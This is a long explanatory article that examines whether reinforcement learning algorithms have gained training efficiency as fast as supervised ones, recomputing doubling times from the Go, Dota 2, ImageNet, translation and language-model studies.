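# Whether reinforcement learning algorithms improve at the same rate as supervised learning algorithms

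## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to become more efficient?

A machine learning system acquires a skill by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score well on some measure. This takes computation and data, and over time researchers find procedures that reach the same score with less of either. Algorithmic progress is this reduction in the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance on the same hardware, so it includes better ways of using a chip but not gains from faster chips.

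The pace of improvement is usually summarized as a doubling time, the time it takes for efficiency to double and the resource needed for fixed performance to halve. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reported doubling times of 16 months in image recognition, 4 months in the board game Go and 25 days in the video game Dota 2. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated about 8 months for language models, and Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, estimated 10 to 18 months for Atari games. The Go and Dota 2 systems, which used reinforcement learning, had shorter doubling times than the image and language models, which used supervised learning. But the Atari systems also used reinforcement learning, and their doubling time was close to those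 of the supervised models. The Atari figure is also not directly comparable with the others, because it measures how much experience an algorithm needs, while they measure how much computation it needs.

### Two ways of learning

Supervised learning works from a fixed collection of examples with the answers attached. ImageNet, the standard collection in image recognition, pairs photographs with the names of the objects in them. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the answers come from the text itself. The model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the correct answer is the token that actually follows. In both cases, the data exist before training starts and don't depend on what the model does.

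The main resource is then training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. Hernandez and Brown calculate it for an image classifier by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in each pass through the dataset, and the number of passes. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, took 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, matched its accuracy after 4 passes, and each pass required about half as many operations, so the total fell by a factor of 44.

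In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent generates its own data by acting in an environment. It receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. An Atari agent, for example, receives the pixels on the screen, picks a joystick movement and gets the points that the game awards. Because the agent's actions affect what data it gets, an algorithm can become more efficient through better exploration, which means choosing actions that yield more informative data. Supervised learning largely lacks this option. Offline reinforcement learning is a hybrid of the two, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of behaviour. Better exploration cannot help there, so Dorner expects slower progress in the long run.

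In board games, the agent can also supply its own opponent. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, plays against itself. As Jones (2021) explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a tree search looks ahead through possible continuations, which makes the network play better than it would alone, and the network then trains on the resulting games.

### What reinforcement learning costs

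Every step that an agent takes in its environment is a sample. On Atari researchers count frames of the game. Dorner defines sample efficiency as

sample efficiency = 1 / (samples needed to reach a given score on a given task)

Samples are very easy to generate in a simulator. DQN, which set the first standard result on Atari in 2015, trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second (Dorner prints 38.6 hours, evidently a slip for days). A later agent used 90 billion frames, or 47.6 years of play. Nobody can run a physical robot for 47 years to teach it one task, and robots are also slow and fragile. Dorner therefore treats samples as a limited resource in their own right.

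Training compute is a separate measure of efficiency, and an agent can use more of it to learn from fewer frames. For example, it can store its past experience and train on the same frames repeatedly. Dorner cites tuned versions of Rainbow, a 2017 descendant of DQN, that became more than ten times as sample-efficient, in one case with 32 times the compute per sample. If both figures hold for the same runs, total compute rose by as much as a factor of three, so the algorithm became less compute-efficient even as it needed far fewer frames. Dorner regards the 32 as extreme, and most of the other improvements on Atari seem to have required far less extra compute.

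Game-playing programs also use search compute, which is the computation needed to look ahead during play. AlphaZero searches during training, where the work counts as training compute, and again in every match. Jones trained AlphaZero agents on Hex, a board game whose size is easy to vary, and found that training compute and search compute during play can substitute for each other. On a 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times more compute could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the compute during play. A team could therefore train less and search more during matches without losing strength, which would look like an efficiency gain if only training compute were counted. This problem hardly affects the image recognition figures, because image classifiers like AlexNet answer in a single pass.

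### Fixed performance and fixed budget

If performance is plotted against training compute for an old method and a more efficient new one, both curves rise, and the new method's curve lies above and to the left of the old one's. A fixed-performance measure looks at the horizontal gap between the curves, comparing the compute each method needs to reach the same performance. A fixed-budget measure looks at the vertical gap, comparing the performance each method reaches with the same compute.

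Dorner, like Hernandez and Brown, prefers the width, which measures how much less training is needed to reach the same performance. Halving the number of frames means the same thing in any game, but Dorner points out that it is unclear whether doubling the score is twice as good in any meaningful sense. Hernandez and Brown similarly argue that a five-point rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%.

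The width may still depend on the accuracy level where it is measured. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target and that a higher one would have shown faster progress. Hernandez and Brown had checked one higher target and found a doubling time for efficiency of 17 months instead of 16, which is reassuring, but that check compares only two networks.

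How the width and the height relate is easiest to see where one study works out both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, condense language models' results on many tests into a single capability score C, and assume that it rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithm. If b rises by Δb in a year, the fixed-budget gain is Δb and the fixed-performance gain is exp(Δb / k). With the central values of Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

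The exponential makes this result very sensitive to k. If Δb stays at 0.3, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the yearly factor from about 4.5 to about 12. The study obtains these two values of k for two generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Across the whole study, the yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50, while the fixed-budget gain ranges only from about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Researchers can therefore know fairly well how much better a method performs and still have a poor idea of how much compute it saves.

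Compute-equivalent gain measures any kind of improvement as the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), building on work by Davidson and colleagues (2023), defines this factor as a function of compute: if the old algorithm trains with compute C, and the new one does equally well with C / f(C), the gain is f(C). The gain can differ between small runs and large ones, so a claim that a method is "ten times more efficient" is incomplete without the reference compute.

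Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency over those years, and got a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. The product is meant to capture how much a developer would have had to scale up 2012 methods, with bigger models and more data but no new ideas, to match the systems of 2018. Hernandez and Brown label this part of their paper speculative. The 25-fold figure comes from image recognition alone, while the largest runs included systems for Go and Dota 2. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls effective compute "a relative metric", since its value depends on the chosen measure of performance.

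Those measures differ from field to field. Supervised models are usually measured by accuracy or by loss, the average prediction error that training reduces. A language model's loss is low when it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Atari researchers use the human-normalized score, on which random play is 0% and the average of professional game testers, after about two hours of practice, is 100%. In two-player games, where results depend on the opponent, researchers usually use Elo ratings; the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected result of a match. There is no obvious way to convert one of these measures into another.

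### From an efficiency factor to a doubling time

If efficiency grows at a constant rate with doubling time T, then after an elapsed time t it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power t / T. Solving for T gives

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(efficiency factor)

Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched the strength of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, with 8 times less compute about 12 months later. An eightfold gain is three doublings, so efficiency doubled about every 4 months.

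The formula gives a rate for any two results, even when that rate isn't meaningful. Ho and colleagues note in a footnote that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

Fitting a trend to more than two results gives a different answer from a calculation based on only two. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, published a dated list of networks that each set a new record for the least compute needed to reach AlexNet-level accuracy. The last column below shows the formula's result for each neighbouring pair.

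| Network | Date | Compute saving over AlexNet | Doubling time since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1× | |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3× | 13 months |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11× | 23 months |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21× | 3 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25× | 47 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 44× | 13 months |

The two endpoints, a factor of 44 over just under 84 months, give a doubling time of 15.4 months. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six factors gives 15.8 months, and the published figure is 16. The choice of method makes little difference over seven years, but the choice of systems matters a great deal over short periods. MobileNet and ShuffleNet alone give a doubling time of 3 months, while the two ShuffleNets alone give one of nearly four years. The estimates for Go and Dota 2 also come from short periods,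 with the 4-month doubling time for Go based on two systems about a year apart and the 25-day doubling time for Dota 2 based on two training runs a couple of months apart.

A related error is to fit a trend only to record-setting results, which can show a fast doubling time despite long stagnation. Dorner's method for Atari guards against this by counting each new publication as a measurement of the state of the art on its date, even if it sets no record. Periods without progress then flatten the trend.

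### Cheaper repeats and new capabilities

All of these rates describe how quickly the resources needed to repeat an old result decrease, not how quickly research produces results that nobody had achieved before. Hernandez and Brown illustrate the difference with Go. Scaling up DQN until it played as well as AlphaGo, the first version of the program, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. A series that begins with AlphaGo Zero does not include the compute that AlphaGo's designers saved by inventing a better method.

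Hernandez and Brown argue, without measuring it, that new capabilities make up most of algorithmic progress and that their own figures are underestimates. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of automation by AI, raises the opposite possibility, that research reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it produces new ones. If so, a short doubling time is a poor guide to how soon new capabilities will arrive. Effective compute cannot settle the disagreement because it combines both kinds of progress in one number.

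Reaching the same result with fewer samples is still valuable. Dorner gives the examples of driving and traffic light control, which agents can already learn in simulation and which would be valuable in the real world. The cost of learning in the real world is the obstacle, and greater sample efficiency would reduce it.

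## How fast has training efficiency improved in vision and language?

Researchers can measure efficiency gains in supervised learning by directly comparing the compute that old and new methods need, or by fitting a trend to published results. Direct comparisons have given doubling times of 16 months for image classifiers, 4 to 6 months for machine translation and about 18 months for small language models. Trends in published results have given 8 to 9 months for image classifiers and for language models up to 2023, and 2 to 5 months for more recent language models. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of progress, especially whether they include better training data.

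### Retraining old image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute 15 image classifiers released after AlexNet needed to match its accuracy, retraining most of them from public code. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 79.1%, meaning the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. Two of the 15, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet. The 16-month doubling time is based on the five classifiers that set new records for the lowest compute.

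A network can save compute by making fewer passes through the images or by using fewer operations in each pass. GoogLeNet made 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but used about 2.6 times as many operations in each, so it needed 4.3 times less compute overall. The first ShuffleNet made 3.8 times fewer passes than AlexNet and used 5.5 times fewer operations in each. EfficientNet-b0 made 22 times fewer passes, and that reduction alone corresponds to a doubling time of about 19 months. This is the closest ImageNet result to Dorner's measure of experience on Atari, although each pass reuses the same images, whereas an Atari agent has to collect new frames.

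The 44-fold figure partly reflects how long AlexNet's designers chose to train it. The network had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the reduction in compute would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. Over seven years, that would lengthen the doubling time only slightly, to about 17 months.

A change to the training schedule had a larger effect. The learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each step, and the standard schedule cut it tenfold after 30 passes through the data. Many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy right after that cut. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with no meaningful change in final accuracy. The adjustment seems fair, because designers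 had tuned the later networks for much higher accuracy than AlexNet's, and more tuning for AlexNet's level could only have increased their measured efficiency. But it also shows that details of the setup can change the measured efficiency by a factor of two or more.

Hernandez and Brown also checked a higher target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, which EfficientNet-b1 reached with a tenth of the compute. They give a doubling time of 17 months, which doesn't fit the rest of the paper. A tenfold saving over four years, the period they list, implies a doubling time of about 14 months. Elsewhere they put the gap between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet at three and a half years, which implies about 13 months. Progress at the higher target may therefore have been somewhat faster than at AlexNet's level, not slightly slower as the 17-month figure suggests.

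Counting operations also leaves out some savings, such as those from faster low-precision arithmetic and software that keeps chips busier. This is one reason the dollar cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy in DawnBench, a public contest, fell much faster than the number of operations.

### Machine translation

For translation, Hernandez and Brown worked from other researchers' training runs instead of retraining anything. They used WMT-14, a standard test of translation from English to French. Seq2Seq, a system from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most of today's language models, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in its basic version and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through training. The saving is

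4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

A larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. It matched GNMT, Google's translation system of a year earlier, about 68% of the way through. GNMT had needed 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, so the saving is

1.4 × 10^20 / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 9

A 61-fold saving in three years means efficiency doubled every 6 months, and a ninefold saving in one year means it doubled every 4 months. The second rate matches Hernandez and Brown's estimate for Go. Translation is supervised learning, so doubling times this short are not unique to reinforcement learning. However, both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they may reflect one unusually good invention more than a sustainable pace.

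### Fitting a trend to published results

Experiments like these cover few systems. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu instead collected the ImageNet accuracy of 124 models, along with the publication date, the number of training images and an estimate of the training compute. They then fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates performance to compute and data, and added a term for time. In their model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and the logarithm of effective compute is

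C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

If a later model is more accurate than an earlier one with the same compute and data, the fit attributes the difference to the time term, and so to better algorithms. Each year adds α_year to C, and doubling the compute adds α_compute × ln 2, so the doubling time in years is ln 2 × α_compute / α_year. The central estimates are 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, which give a doubling time of about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of their data and got a mean of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25 months. They also fitted a similar time term for data, but couldn't distinguish it from zero.

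A halving time of nine months is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, AlexNet's low accuracy target explains only part of the gap. They estimate that the compute needed for 60% top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's single best guess, halved every 7.7 months. AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure, so their rate is about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's at roughly the same accuracy. The halving time shortens only to 6.7 months for an 80% target, but drops to 0.67 months for 88%, near the limit of what the models could do.

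The choice of models may explain more. Erdil and Besiroglu used results as originally published rather than later reruns, because newer software can improve a rerun of an old network and so hide some of the progress. They also excluded networks designed by automated search. EfficientNet, the last network in Hernandez and Brown's series, was designed using such a search, so this rule appears to exclude it.

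Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in their 2024 study. They started from a scaling law for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially over time, so a later model behaves as if it were larger and had more data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data.

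They fitted the curve to the performance of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two collections of Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They also tried around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted the performance of unseen models gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. A later recalculation on updated data widened the range for the main estimate to about 2 to 21 months.

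Ho and colleagues also estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 compared with other designs (interval 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. This is far less than the 61-fold saving in translation, although that comparison also includes anything else that improved between 2014 and 2017.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a saving of about 22,000-fold. No pair of models in the data shows a saving close to that, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with as much compute as developers used in 2023. Ho and colleagues also note that developers usually adopted better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

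Training efficiency can double quickly even when algorithms account for less than half of the overall improvement in models. Ho and colleagues attribute only 5 to 40% of the improvement in language models to algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs. The split was more even in image classification. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's results by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, attributes about 45% of the improvement to algorithms, 45% to compute and 10% to larger datasets.

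### Estimates for recent language models

Newer language models quickly reach the top score on any one test, so measuring a long trend requires several tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, combines 38. It assigns each test a difficulty and each model a capability, and uses the difference between them to calculate the model's expected score. This puts models on the same scale even if they were never given the same test. The paper's central estimate, based on the most capable models over time, is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. The estimate based on the models with the best algorithms at each date is ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

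The high end of both ranges comes from LLaMA 3.1, which appeared to benefit least from extra compute among the study's three model families. Ho and colleagues say they trust the LLaMA 3.1 figures less but had no strong reason to drop them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, estimated a still faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, it tracked how the least compute needed to reach each of several capability levels fell over time, and fitted a line for each level. The median rate is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average, with weights that MIRI chose by judgement, is about 60-fold. The average is fragile because one level produced a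 rate of about 30,000-fold per year. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who was lead author of both earlier studies, reviews these estimates. His best guess is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This guess covers all stages of training, and he says it might change from day to day. As a check, he compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that used about the same training compute and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies a gain of only two- to fivefold a year.

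Some other recent estimates are also lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It also cites *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used open models to estimate a gain of about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware.

The table converts the main estimates to the same units.

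| Source | Systems | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, 2014–2017 | 3.9× | 6 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5× | 9 months (3.6 to 25) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, combined tests | 6× | 4.6 months (2 to no progress) |
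| MIRI | Language models, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2 to 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Language models, all training | 10× | 3.6 months (2 to 12) |

### Why the estimates disagree

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the later estimates also reflect some gains from post-training. Post-training includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through problems. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on it, so nobody has been able to properly measure how fast its efficiency has improved.

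Catch-up rates can also be fast because later developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The usual accounting ignores the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to repeat an existing result, but this is much weaker evidence of how much compute the first model to reach a new level would need.

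The 2024 study also has a statistical problem, described in Whitfill (2025), *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The fitted formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year, but some are ahead, and the quality of a developer's algorithms can affect how much data it chooses to use. If developers with better algorithms tend to use less data, models trained on small datasets will do surprisingly well, extra data will look less useful than it is, and the fit will overstate algorithmic progress. If they tend to use more data, the fit will understate it.

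Whitfill thinks it is hard to know whether the estimated rate of progress is too high or too low, but offers one piece of evidence that it is too high. β, the exponent that determines how quickly loss falls with more data, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so if the fitted value is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the doubling time would increase from 8 months to about six years. Whitfill describes the argument as very much a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

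Whitfill also ran simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when better algorithms tended to be used with smaller datasets, and 16.5% when they tended to be used with larger ones, with a correlation of 0.5 in each case. These estimates depend on how much developers' algorithms differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The *Rosetta Stone* method avoids part of the problem, because it measures the effect of compute within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. It still finds a sixfold gain per year, which is evidence against a ninefold overstatement. But it estimates the effect of compute from just 12 models, four in each family. Whitfill suggests that researchers could run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or look for cases where something unrelated to algorithm quality changed how much compute developers used.

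### Better data or better algorithms?

A model can need less compute because its algorithm learns more from the same text, or because the text is better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 study cannot separate the two. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data matters far more. Drawing on experience in the field, he lists only a few recent algorithmic changes with a large effect, and says that most others had a much smaller effect than better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible, partly because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, don't look different enough to explain a millionfold gain in efficiency, which is what tenfold a year would produce over the nearly six years between them.

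For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public training recipe, meaning the network design and training settings, and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text from OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model. Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, because comparing loss would be unfair when the training text differs.

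At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51-fold per year, which is a doubling time of about 20 months. The newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24-fold per year, which is a doubling time of about 39 months. Changing both together gave 1.57-fold per year, a doubling time of about 18 months. This is slower than any of the statistical trends, but much faster than the six-year doubling time that Whitfill's ninefold correction would imply.

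Patel and Han describe the gains from text and recipes as mostly independent, since adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The compute savings are harder to reconcile with this, because independent savings should multiply to about 44-fold, but 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over the six years. Either the two kinds of improvement overlap, or the estimated savings are too noisy to multiply. Some of the estimates also depend on which public recipe and dataset represent each year. The Pile, a large and varied collection that includes computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because so little of it resembles the test questions.

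The split may also differ for large models. The experiment used about a millionth of the 10^25 FLOP that Ho and colleagues took as typical of leading models in 2024. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't show. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found much smaller gains at low compute, where they could account for less than 100-fold of the supposed 22,000-fold saving.

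Data also affects comparisons with image recognition. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same ImageNet photographs, so their 16-month doubling time includes no gains from better data. The closest equivalent for language is Patel and Han's 39-month figure for recipes alone.

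## How fast has efficiency improved in Go, Dota 2 and chess?

The idea that algorithms improve fastest in games comes mainly from Hernandez and Brown's doubling times of 4 months in Go and 25 days in Dota 2, each based on a single pair of training runs. The compute savings were large, about eightfold in Go and fivefold in Dota 2, but the doubling times depend heavily on the dates chosen for each pair. Part of the Dota 2 saving also comes from avoiding the extra compute used when the earlier system was changed during training. Chess and Go programs improved much more slowly over several decades, although those long-run figures measure how well programs search during play, not how efficiently they train.

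### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

The Google-owned laboratory DeepMind built all the Go programs in this comparison. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 took several months to train, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and overtook that version after 36 hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the same version in 8 hours. These times are a poor measure of efficiency, because AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips just to generate its practice games. Hernandez and Brown lacked the information to estimate the compute used to train the Lee Sedol version, so they compared AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero.

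They combined two numbers. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a survey of the compute used in well-known training runs, supplied an estimate that AlphaZero's full run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. But AlphaZero had already matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the compute needed for equal strength was lower still:

4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

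An eightfold saving in about a year gives the 4-month doubling time.

The matching point is hard to locate. The fully trained AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40 in a 100-game match, a lead of about 70 Elo points. If the two were level after 390,000 steps, the remaining 310,000 steps added only those 70 points, so a small error in measured strength could shift the matching point by many steps. Even so, the 4.4-fold saving alone would give a doubling time of 5.6 months.

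It is also unclear which version of AlphaGo Zero the calculation uses. AlphaZero's opponent in that match had trained for three days, but DeepMind also trained a longer version for 40 days, as *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) notes. Hernandez and Brown don't specify a version for either the compute estimate or the point at which AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero. If the compute estimate is for the 40-day run and the matching point is for the three-day version, the eightfold figure overstates the saving, because AlphaZero would have matched a weaker system than the one whose compute they counted.

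The choice of publication date affects the estimate more. The AlphaGo Zero paper appeared in October 2017, the AlphaZero preprint in December 2017 and its journal version in December 2018. Hernandez and Brown cite the journal version, which explains their interval of about a year. If the system in the preprint was equally efficient, the same efficiency gain took seven weeks, which is a doubling time of 16 days. When one laboratory develops two systems in close succession, the gap between publications is a poor measure of how long the improvement took.

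DeepMind wanted AlphaZero to learn Go, chess and shogi with one algorithm, so efficiency wasn't its main purpose either. DeepMind gave up some techniques that worked only for Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting it, which doesn't change a position's meaning in Go. AlphaZero didn't do this, because chess and shogi lack these symmetries. It also updated a single network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate practice games only after it had beaten the previous best by a set margin. The eightfold saving is the net effect of all the differences between the two runs, including any that made AlphaZero less efficient.

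### OpenAI Five and the Rerun

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made roughly 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. It trained against current and past versions of itself from June 2018, and beat the world champions, OG, on 13 April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). By then it had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, each of which is about 10^20 operations.

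OpenAI then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the code and the game. It used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, so the saving was

770 / 150 ≈ 5.1

The stated errors allow anything from about 4.6 to 5.7. A factor of 5.1 in two months gives the doubling time of 25 days.

Hernandez and Brown's figure of two months appears to be a mistake. They count from the match against OG, and their figure fits the end date for Rerun in the main text of the Dota 2 paper, 12 June. But the appendix gives 12 July, and only that date fits the paper's statement that the run, which began on 18 May, took two months. The July date makes the interval since the match 90 days, and OpenAI's own summary of their research also gives three months. The doubling time is then 38 days.

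The doubling time also depends on which dates we compare, because OpenAI Five trained for ten months. It started with the methods of June 2018 and finished with those of April 2019. The two runs started 46 weeks apart, which gives a doubling time of about four and a half months.

| Comparison | Saving | Time counted | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, as published | 8× | 12 months | 4 months |
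| Go, comparing full training runs | 4.4× | 12 months | 5.6 months |
| Go, up to the AlphaZero preprint | 8× | 7 weeks | 16 days |
| Dota 2, as published | 5.1× | 2 months | 25 days |
| Dota 2, OG match to end of Rerun | 5.1× | 90 days | 38 days |
| Dota 2, start of run to start of run | 5.1× | 46 weeks | 4.5 months |

Hernandez and Brown mark both game rates with an asterisk because the periods are short and the work came mostly from one research group rather than a large scientific community. They say this puts the rates in "a different regime" from those in image recognition and translation. By that standard, their ninefold saving in translation should also have an asterisk, because it covers a single year and Google researchers built both systems.

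They also caution that some of the original Dota 2 run's compute went into adapting to patches, which they say the game's publisher, Valve, released about every two weeks.

### Did the Rerun have a better algorithm?

Berner and colleagues list 15 major changes during the original run, only three of which were new numbered versions of the game. The OpenAI team made most of the others: it gave the agent more information about the game, let it use more items and actions, and expanded the network from about 44 million to 157 million parameters. The two-week interval seems to describe all of these changes together, not just Valve's patches.

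The team used techniques it called surgery to avoid starting again each time. When it enlarged the network, for example, it set the new parameters so that the agent would initially behave exactly as before, and then continued training. This kept the agent's existing skill but may have limited how far it could improve. Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than the Rerun, which was trained from scratch. Some of OpenAI Five's extra compute therefore went into training a network still shaped by its earlier training, which a fresh run avoids even with the same algorithm.

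The comparison also treats the two systems differently. Hernandez and Brown's method counts the final training run but not the experiments that led to it. For AlexNet, that means one run with a finished design. OpenAI Five's final run included much of the development work, since the team adjusted the design and the training settings along the way. The Rerun included none of this work. Berner and colleagues therefore warn that the compute figure for OpenAI Five needs "a large grain of salt", but say that this doesn't apply to the Rerun. If the team had started afresh after five months, it could have used the same total compute, yet the official figure would have left out everything before the restart.

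Surgery may have saved a lot of compute. If the team had retrained from scratch after each of about 20 changes, using as much compute each time as the Rerun did, it would have needed some 3,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly four times what OpenAI Five used. This comparison is crude, because the team would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. But it shows that a run can look like an efficient way to develop a system even if it looks inefficient for training the finished one.

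Batch size may also explain some of the saving. In small experiments, Berner and colleagues found that using eight times as much data and hardware at each update made early training only about 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same skill took roughly three times as much compute. OpenAI Five ran at one to three times the scale of the Rerun. At the larger scale, it probably used extra compute to finish sooner, although Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches become more worthwhile later in training.

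However, the compute saving at equal skill was more than fivefold. By the end of training, the Rerun was winning more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five, so it must have reached OpenAI Five's level using less than 150 petaflop/s-days.

Some of the saving certainly came from better methods. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have trained the Rerun without the lessons of the original run. Measuring the contribution of better methods would require training the June 2018 design from scratch on the final version of the game and comparing the compute it used with the Rerun's. Without that experiment, the fivefold figure is weaker evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress than about the compute saved by repeating a finished project instead of developing it.

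### Would the gains have to continue?

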